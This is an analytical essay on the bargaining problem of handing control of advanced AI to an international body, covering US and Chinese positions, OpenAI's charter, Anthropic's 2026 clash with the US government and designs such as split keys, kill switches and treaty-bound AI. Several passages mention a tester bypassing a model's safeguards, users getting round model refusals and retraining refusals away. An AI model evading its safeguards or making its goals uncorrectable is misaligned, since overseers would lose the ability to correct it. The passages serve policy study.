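China has been more welcoming to international governance. At the UN meetings of September 2025, it supported a central role for the UN (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). At the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He also offered $20 million for regional cooperation and promised new institutions for areas such as digital technology and data flows (Prokerala).

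China could be as greedy and as fearful as the United States and still support a central UN role. A country that is behind has more to gain from pooling control, and China could veto any decision that had to go through the Security Council. It also gives up little by supporting a UN role as long as nobody specifies what the UN would control. In these statements, China has not offered to put Chinese models or data centres under anyone else's authority.

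The UN has also not asked for the centralised control that Kratsios rejected. Secretary-General António Guterres described its new arrangements to the Security Council as a scientific panel and an annual dialogue (United Nations transcript), and a UN official quoted in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* said that regulation would stay with sovereign states.

Britain's proposal is more specific. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

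- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's reasons are similar to those for a handover. The day before his announcement, the heads of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to him that no known method could make a model consistently act as its developers intend (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). But both the compact and the oversight body that twenty countries called for in September 2026 would leave every model and data centre with its present owner.

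The United States can accept international texts that require little of it. It joined 91 countries and organisations in signing the Delhi Declaration at the February summit, after refusing to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier, as Brookings notes. Kratsios rejected global governance at the same February event, so the administration evidently distinguishes endorsing a declaration from accepting an authority. That distinction is compatible with every possible reason for refusing a handover.

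### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

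In the charter clause, OpenAI asks for nothing in return. The clause reserves no share of the income for OpenAI's investors and no votes for its managers, and it does not say how the other project would have to treat OpenAI. A company strongly motivated by fear would be expected to mention such terms. OpenAI may also have left them out because it was not thinking about a transfer of power at all, or because it expected to negotiate protections later.

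However, the promise applies when OpenAI is behind. Suppose staying in the race is worth 60 to a company that is ahead, but only 15 to one whose rival will probably finish within two years. The second company gives up much less by joining the rival, so its promise is weak evidence of what it would do with a lead. A leader that wanted to end the race would need a clause that applied when it was winning.

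OpenAI also decides for itself whether the condition has been met. It can judge that a rival is not safety-conscious enough, or that the rival's chances of success are just below even, and no outsider can overrule it. OpenAI has more reason to find fault with a rival as its own business becomes more valuable, so the promise is not very credible. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing, although the heads of both companies had publicly said that the industry should slow down.

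### How the US government treated Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is the best available evidence of how a company might be treated by its own state. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American firm to receive that label, according to R Street, a free-market think tank. Anthropic went to court to have the label removed.

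The second penalty came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Governments had used export controls on AI chips before, but this was the first time anyone had enforced them against access to a model.

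The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models, including one of OpenAI's, also had.

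About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press). Both models were back on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

It is hard to know how much the February quarrel influenced the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Just Security also found it unclear why the government had singled out the company. Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, wondered whether the White House was using the law as a weapon against Anthropic (Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*). But a government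 that mainly wanted revenge would probably not have relented after 19 days. Most plausibly, officials had a real security concern and were little inclined to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

### What a company could learn from it

The government's written limits gave Anthropic no protection. An executive order issued earlier that June had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models, yet R Street says the directive to Anthropic imposed exactly that. The administration could reply that it had used a different law, much as Western governments could say in 2011 that they had never promised Gaddafi anything about a civil war. A few days before the directive, Heath (2026) had warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

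A company can sue the government, but courts are slow. The case about the February label was still unresolved when the June order arrived, and the models were available again before a court could have settled whether export-control law supported that order. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the law is a strained fit for the order, while Rozenshtein finds the fit at least plausible.

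The contract dispute may be more worrying than the withdrawal. A company that handed its models to the state would probably want limits on their use, such as a ban on domestic surveillance. Anthropic had such limits in a contract, insisted on them, and lost its government business. After a handover it would have had much less leverage, because the government would already have had the models.

Anthropic had not handed over anything, yet the government could still switch off its best products with a letter. Refusing a handover does not keep a company safe from its government. The risk of mistreatment lowers the value of staying ahead as well as the value of a handover deal. If that risk were the same either way, fear of it would give the company no reason to refuse.

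A company that handed over its models would probably face a different risk from Anthropic's in June, because the government still needed Anthropic then. Rozenshtein thinks officials wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could have weakened confidence in the whole American AI industry. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could turn it off. As long as only Anthropic could run its models, hurting the company also hurt those customers. A government that held the models could push the company aside and still supply its customers.

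The damage was also limited. Anthropic's shares began trading in November after what Hürriyet Daily News called the biggest stock-market listing ever. Investors would probably not have paid so much if they had feared that the government would ruin the company, though they may have assumed that Anthropic would keep its models.

In February Kratsios promised buyers of American AI infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." Four months later his government cut off foreign users of two American models. The promise did not strictly cover these models, because Anthropic ran them on its own servers. But a foreign government deciding whether to depend on American AI would notice how quickly access could end.

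### What the companies ask for

The behaviour of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, best fits the fear motive. Days before the June order, he published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He was willing to give the government an important power and asked for a guarantee about how it would be used. By September the government had given him good reason to distrust it, and he was still calling on the industry to slow down.

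Anthropic may also have other motives. A power to block releases would apply to its competitors as well, and a slowdown that covers everyone lets whoever is ahead stay ahead. Under the proposal, Anthropic would keep control of its models and data centres. Publishing an essay also requires little sacrifice. A company would give better evidence of its motives by turning down a profitable release because a fair regulator had asked it to.

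Other companies also seem to want predictable treatment. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry wanted a return to the kind of regulation they had faced under President Biden after the government's plans for vetting models became known. A company that prefers strict rules it can read in advance to loose ones that officials can change overnight is probably worried about arbitrary treatment. It has reason to worry, since four months after the June order the administration had still not published its framework for model releases. Conner lists basic open questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company could not hand its models to an international body.

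*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting AI companies choose to accept oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. In exchange, the law would protect them from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If a legislature adopted this, the number of companies that joined would give some idea of how much they value legal protection. This bargain is smaller than handing over control, though, because the companies would keep their models. A later legislature could also repeal the protection.

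### Nobody has made the offer

Nobody has publicly offered any leader in AI protection in return for handing over control. No government has publicly proposed to the United States, China or a company that it give up its models in exchange for a stated share of the income, a stated number of votes and a way to enforce both. Researchers have designed treaties and joint projects but have not made such an offer. Officials may have discussed more in private, for example in the dialogue between the United States and China.

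The record therefore doesn't include any leader's response to a safe deal, which would be the best evidence of whether leaders are acting out of fear or greed. A government that flatly refuses "all efforts" might reject any terms, or it might not have seen any worth considering. Governments also tend to state their positions more firmly before a negotiation than during it.

Still, the American statements are some evidence of motive. Trump has said openly that he wants to keep the lead, which is more believable than a claim of fear would have been. His government has not asked for guarantees against a receiver, and it hesitated over a reporting system that had no foreign receiver. Both facts suggest that Washington's position comes more from wanting to stay ahead and doubting the danger than from fear of mistreatment. Its talk of sovereignty fits the control motive, but a government with any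 of these motives would find such talk useful.

A government that thinks the dangers "won't happen" has no reason to draft terms for a handover, so the absence of requests for guarantees is weak evidence that it would feel safe under an international majority. If it came to believe in the danger, fears it has never needed to express might become its main objection.

Britain's G20 presidency could partly test whether leaders refuse to hand over their models because they fear what a receiver would do with them. The Manchester Compact would transfer no models, so that fear could not explain a refusal. If Washington rejected the compact even with China bound by the same rules and inspections, greed, a desire for control or doubt about the danger would look more likely. Secrecy could also explain a refusal, since Barnett points out that states may keep AI chips in sensitive military data centres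 and refuse to let foreign inspectors near them.

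## Proposed protections and how each could fail

Researchers have designed many protections that a handover deal could include, but they designed most of them for a leader's promises to its rivals. A former leader needs protections that still work once the receiver has the stronger AI, which makes the receiver better at breaking codes, designing chips and managing without old partners.

### Making a broken promise expensive

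Patell and Guest classify ways of making a promise credible by when the promiser incurs a cost and whether that cost depends on later behaviour. They take four kinds of cost from Quek and add a fifth method, the foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of breaking the promise. They apply all five to an American promise of restraint. In a handover, the receiver makes the promise, so the receiver would have to bear the cost.

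| Method | How it works | A version for the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A cost that falls only on a promise-breaker | A public pledge that its member governments would be ashamed to break |
| Sunk cost | A cost paid now, whatever happens later | A large signing payment to the leader |
| Installment cost | A cost paid over time, whatever happens | Upkeep of a permanent court for the former leader's complaints |
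| Reducible cost | A cost paid now and recovered by keeping the promise | A deposit that a third party holds |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Breaking the promise becomes impossible | AI systems that cannot act against the former leader |

Sunk and installment costs do not restrain a receiver that has grown strong, because it incurs them whether or not it keeps its word. They also do not reveal its intentions, because a hostile receiver would accept them as readily as an honest one. A signing payment may still be worth having, because it compensates the leader for part of the risk.

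Tying hands and reducible costs can change what the receiver does later. In Patell and Guest's model, they work whenever the receiver would lose at least as much as it gained by breaking its promise. Even a hostile receiver would then keep its promise, so the leader would not need to find out whether it was hostile. In the earlier bargaining example, the receiver could secure 9 by force, and the leader would sign only if that fell to about 4.44. The penalty would therefore have to take about 4.56 from the receiver when it considered breaking the promise. If AI had made the economy ten times larger by then, the receiver would gain about 46 by cheating, and a penalty fixed at today's value would offset only a tenth of that gain.

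The shame of breaking a promise is unlikely to grow with the economy. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States profited. Voters in countries that had once trailed the leader might be just as willing to forgive a broken promise that gave them a larger share.

The penalty also has to deter governments that did not sign the deal. Patell and Guest show that if a promise-maker may turn aggressive, the threatened state should hold back only while the probability of aggression is below the loss from acting now divided by the loss from being exploited. For the leader who could get 60 by staying ahead, this gives the same one-in-six limit as before.

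A penalty is more dependable if nobody has to vote for it. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, so one permanent member could bring them back by vetoing that resolution. A former leader could ask for a similar rule, under which the receiver loses access to certain chips after a complaint unless the former leader agrees otherwise. This would help a former leader that is always outvoted, but it would also let that country punish an honest receiver with a false complaint. The chips would also have to be somewhere the receiver could not take them.

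### Votes, keys and switches in Forethought's design

In January 2026 Forethought proposed a joint AGI project that gives the leader far better terms than the 40 percent of votes in the opening example. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to further members. Votes would follow ownership, but companies and individuals who buy shares would get none.

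With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. The other members would have at most 48 percent, so they could not pass anything the United States opposed. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, choosing the company that builds the AI or amending the treaty, need two thirds of the votes. To pass one, the United States would need nearly 15 points from other members, which the eight other founders could barely supply if they all voted with it.

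The American position might be even stronger than this. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and nonvoting shares didn't count toward the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to make major decisions alone. Forethought's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders, but its draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

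The United States is much less secure against actions that don't need a vote.

| Action | What it takes | Could the United States do it alone? | Could the others do it without the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | A majority of votes | Yes | No |
| Major decision | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | No | No |
| Unlocking the model weights | Six of nine founders | No | Yes |
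| Shutting down data centres | Access to a kill switch, which every founder has | Yes, if one founder can act alone | Yes |

The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key. Any six founders could unlock the weights, so six of the United States' eight partners could do it without American consent. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, so those six could also switch off the American data centres and keep running the models on the other half. This would break the treaty, but an American majority on the board could not stop it. The United States could respond by switching off the foreign half, if it noticed in time. Whoever moved first would gain the most, so a rumour that one side was about to act might be enough to make the other act first.

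Forethought included the keys and switches to stop the United States from seizing the project, for instance by taking over the data centres once they had produced AGI. That danger is more obvious than a plot against the United States, which has most of the votes and by far the strongest army. Canada and New Zealand are unlikely to plot against the country that defends them. But if AI made conventional armies much less important, the American army would no longer make up for the weakness in the rules. The United States would also struggle to rebuild the project alone, because four of the other founders are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips.

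Requiring the American key in every group of six would help, since neither side could then unlock the weights without the other. But a model has to be decrypted to run, which would give the staff of a foreign data centre a chance to copy it unless the hardware prevented it. The rule would also cover only existing models, and six founders with half the computing power could train a new one.

The design seems to leave the United States one way to escape the limits on training. Members may not train models with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approves the run and checks that the model cannot automate AI research to a meaningful degree. Approving a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the American majority could apparently approve one by an American company. Enforcing the rules is on the list, so the United States could block any penalty. This would be valuable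 protection for a former leader, and the other founders would probably insist on removing it before they signed.

All these terms are temporary, as they were in Intelsat. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The five years would start with AGI, the event most likely to shift power between members. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) warns that both sides may race to be stronger by the time the old terms expire. The United States could vote against any replacement, but the draft treaty has no provision for a missed deadline. Founders who could already run the models without the United States would have little need for its consent.

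### Chips that the receiver cannot protect

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the depositor keeps a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A deposit returned on a set date would be a much weaker protection, because the United States could wait until it had the deposit back before attacking.

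In a handover, the receiver should make the deposit by placing some of its chips in the former leader's country or a third country, where it could use them but not defend them. In Forethought's design, the American half of the data centres would be such a deposit by the other founders.

The deposit has to grow with the receiver's computing power. Suppose the receiver keeps half of its chips in the host country, then doubles its computing power three times and puts all the new chips at home. The host now holds a sixteenth of the total, and losing that share would do the receiver little harm. The treaty would need to set the deposit as a share of all the receiver's chips, and inspectors would have to count the chips it kept elsewhere, including any it had hidden.

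A strong receiver might also take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the receiver would have to strike both the host and the victim at once. That is harder than striking one of them, but if the former leader is the host, the receiver has to strike only one target.

The parties could build the limits into the chips instead of guarding them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes data centres that run only while they receive signed messages from enough of the countries that hold keys. If there were nine key holders and six messages were required, four countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines, so a former leader would need three allies. Requiring all nine messages would let the former leader stop the machines alone, but it would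 give every other member the same power.

More ambitious designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would let chips enforce agreed limits on how their owner uses them. Patell and Guest cite an estimate by the technology's developers that it may still take several years. A former leader who wanted to rely on it would have to delay the handover until the new chips were ready and had replaced most older ones.

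Locks of this kind protect a former leader until the receiver can break them or make chips without them, and the receiver's stronger AI would help it do both. If the former leader still controlled a factory or machine that nobody else could copy, the locks might protect it for years, and it could watch for attempts to build a replacement. If the receiver controlled the whole supply chain, the locks might last only until the next generation of chips.

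Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The weapon would have to detect an attack, and both its owner and its enemies would have reason to fool it. A missile that switches itself off over the former leader's territory has an easier task, because it only has to determine its location. Either kind of lock would have to cover most of the receiver's arsenal, and inspectors would have to make sure that the receiver was not building replacements without locks.

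### AI systems that obey the treaty

AI developers write model specifications, documents that describe how a system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these specifications, which is close to an existing proposal for AI systems that follow treaties. A receiver's AI might then refuse to sabotage the former leader's power grid or plan the seizure of its data centres. Unlike a fixed deposit, this protection could become stronger as the receiver grew, because a government that relied on AI for its planning and weapons would find it hard to act when the AI refused.

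At present nobody can make an AI system refuse reliably, and users still find ways to get models to do what their developers forbid. The receiver would also have the model weights, so it could easily train the refusals away. Inspectors would therefore have to check the original model, confirm that nobody had changed it since, and rule out secret systems without the restriction.

The restriction would also have to survive into later models. Patell and Guest describe a chain in which each system helps build its successor only if the successor has the same restriction. They consider this extremely difficult. They also consider it dangerous, because it would deliberately make one goal impossible to correct, and people need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. Even an AI that obeyed the restriction could contribute to harm indirectly, by helping with ordinary research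 that the receiver later used to build a weapon without the AI's help.

Even a perfectly obedient AI would enforce only the treaty's terms. In the opening example, the members voted to cut the former leader's share of income from 40 percent to 10, which the rules may have allowed. If they did, an AI bound to the treaty would carry out the cut. The leader would need a treaty that fixed its share and defined mistreatment in advance, but nobody can yet describe the world in which that treaty would apply.

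Forethought goes further and imagines a joint military force strong enough to deter either side and run by AI systems bound to enforce the agreement. This would be the outside enforcer that Acemoglu found missing from bargains over political power. In the past, everyone would have tried to capture such a force. Forethought thinks AI could make capture less of a risk, because the parties would design the controlling systems together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to check. But building AI that trustworthy would require solving much of the alignment problem, and the lack of a solution is one of the main reasons for proposing a handover or a halt.

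### A veto for each superpower

Under a halt, no receiver would get a stronger AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in November 2025, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than developers had used for some models near the frontier.

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could make new decisions only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. Either country could therefore keep new members out, and a hostile majority like the one that threatened the former leader in the opening example could not form. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits on training, chips or research immediately,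 but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Vetoes protect each country from new obligations but also allow obstruction. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do 10²² calculations in roughly a week, so the rule would cover fairly modest projects. China could hold up many American projects without breaking any rule. The United States could retaliate, but the country whose companies trained more models would lose more from obstruction.

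The consensus rule would also make it hard to end the halt. The United States could resume developing more advanced AI only by getting China's consent or leaving the agreement. The drafters want a halt that can last for decades, until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems.

Both countries would keep their chips on their own soil under inspection, so both would retain power. The drafters concede that a country that ignored the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, leaving the others little time to react. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could stretch that time to a decade or more, but people would lose much of the benefit of existing AI. The drafters chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement. A former leader could therefore return to the race if the other side cheated, which reassures the former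 leader but gives the other side a reason to keep worrying.

### A company and its own government

A company cannot balance its government's power with an army or a Security Council veto, so Bostrom would protect it by giving many influential people a stake in it. In his model, one or more AGI companies would sell shares around the world, and foreign governments could buy some, perhaps up to 20 percent for each country. The home government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. It would still regulate the company and could forbid dangerous products. This is mainly a plan for avoiding a handover, because the company would keep its models.

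Companies that build expensive projects in countries with weak courts sometimes take on prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason. Bostrom admits that AGI companies may be easier to nationalise than arms manufacturers, which spread their factories across important electoral districts. An AGI company might employ few people, be blamed for unemployment and earn enormous profits, which would make it a tempting target.

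Shareholders also care about different things from the people who run the company. A government that offered them a good price might win their support for taking over the company. It could also divide the opposition by paying domestic investors in full and foreign ones badly. Many shareholders may have little say in any case. Bostrom suggests that some shares could carry 1,000 votes and others only one. If one share in a hundred carried 1,000 votes, its owner would cast 91 percent of the votes.

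Bostrom also proposes keeping data centres and model weights in several countries so that no government could seize everything. This works better for data centres than for weights, because a government that seizes half the data centres gets only half the computing power, while a single copy of the weights contains the whole model. The home government could also forbid the company from sending weights abroad, much as the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

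Courts may offer more protection. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Truman obeyed, and the owners regained control of their mills. But a government that returned a company's model weights could have kept a copy.

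Compensation might not protect the company, because courts usually base it on the market price, which a government could lower by restricting the company's products before taking it over. The price might also prove far too low. Suppose a company is worth 100 today because it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth 1,000 and will otherwise be worth nothing. A government that pays 100 and then succeeds with the company's models has paid a tenth of what they turned out to be worth. A promised share of later profits would fix this, but the government could cancel it, so the original problem would return.

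For an owner who fears not being paid, the best protection is probably full payment before the government receives the models. The owner then doesn't have to trust the government to pay later, but still has to trust it not to tax the money away. Payment doesn't help a founder who wants to limit how the government uses the models, as Anthropic tried to do by contract. A court could order the government to respect those limits after a handover, but the judges would need to find out what officials were secretly doing with the models.

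### When protection looks like a threat

Most protections that would work against a stronger receiver leave the former leader able to seriously harm it. If the former leader keeps enough chips, keys or troops to be safe, it may have enough to take control back, as Myanmar's generals did in 2021. The receiver would expect this and might try to take those means away early, which is the kind of mistreatment they were meant to prevent. If the former leader keeps too little to threaten the receiver, it isn't safe from mistreatment.

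Retained power is most dangerous when it rewards a surprise attack. In the bargaining example, a deal that the leader would barely accept after the first period gives it 5.56 out of 10 and the receiver 4.44. If a fight would destroy 2 and leave each side with 4, both would do better by keeping the deal, so both could feel safe. But if whoever struck first would get 7 and the other side 1, each side would gain by striking first, even though the fight would still destroy 2.

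A kill switch can avoid much of this danger. A former leader that can stop the receiver's AI, but cannot run it, gains little from using the switch first. The receiver still has a reason to treat the former leader well, because mistreatment could lead it to shut the AI down. In Forethought's design, six founders would have the switches, the model weights and half the computing power, so they could stop the American half and keep using their own. A safer design would give every major member a switch but let no group run the models without the former leader.

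A switch that shuts down the whole system is a weak deterrent against small breaches. If the receiver cut the former leader's share from 40 percent to 38, the former leader would be unlikely to shut everything down and lose the 38. The receiver could make many such cuts, as in Fearon's model of small demands. A switch that could turn off a few percent of the machines at a time would be a more believable threat. Forethought suggests leaving retaliation to AI systems that respond in proportion to each breach, even when their owner would prefer not to. The other side would then have to check what those systems would treat as a breach.

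The owner of a switch could also use it for extortion, by demanding 60 percent instead of 40. Requiring several countries to act together makes extortion harder but doesn't protect a former leader who has no allies. Giving the former leader and a group of other members one veto each is probably the best compromise, because either could block decisions but neither could take over. This arrangement would be slow, which might not matter for a decision to train a larger model but could be disastrous during a cyberattack.

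Forethought cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent for staying vulnerable on purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles so that neither could attack safely. An AI agreement could similarly let each side keep a way of disabling the other's systems, while both grew at the same pace. This would require that each side could see how strong the other was and that no single breach would be decisive. Forethought worries that a state might secretly build the technology it needed to break away. This arrangement also suits two powers of similar strength better than a former leader that has handed over nearly everything.

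A partial handover may avoid the worst of the dilemma, because a receiver that never gets the models cannot use them against anyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that countries keep their own regulators and that an international agency monitor them, much as inspectors monitor nuclear power. Countries that failed the agency's checks could not import the most advanced chips. The leader would give up the right to ignore safety rules but would keep its models and data centres.

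The agency could still harm a country by unfairly refusing to certify it. This would matter most to a leader that depended on foreign chip factories. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, so a ban would be hard to get around. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would lose much of its appeal if developers learned to build frontier AI with far fewer chips, or with chips spread over many places. The plan would also leave several countries and companies competing, so it would reduce the dangers of the race less than a single project with a monopoly would.

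Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, since each is weak alone. Suppose a former leader has three protections, each with a 30 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is under 3 percent. But if one breakthrough in the receiver's AI would defeat every lock, key and obedient AI at once, the chance could be close to 30 percent. The former leader would be safer if one protection were something AI cannot easily overcome, such as the only factory for a part that takes years to replace.

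A dependable deal could be very valuable. Forethought gives an example in which two powers would each control 10,000 units of resources if they won the race and 1 unit if they lost. If each cares about proportional gains, so that going from 10 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, an even chance of winning is worth only as much as 100 units for certain. An equal division would give each 5,000. On these assumptions, even a power with a 90 percent chance of winning should accept an equal division if it could be sure that the other side would keep to it. Racing would be the better choice only if its chance of winning were above about 92 percent.
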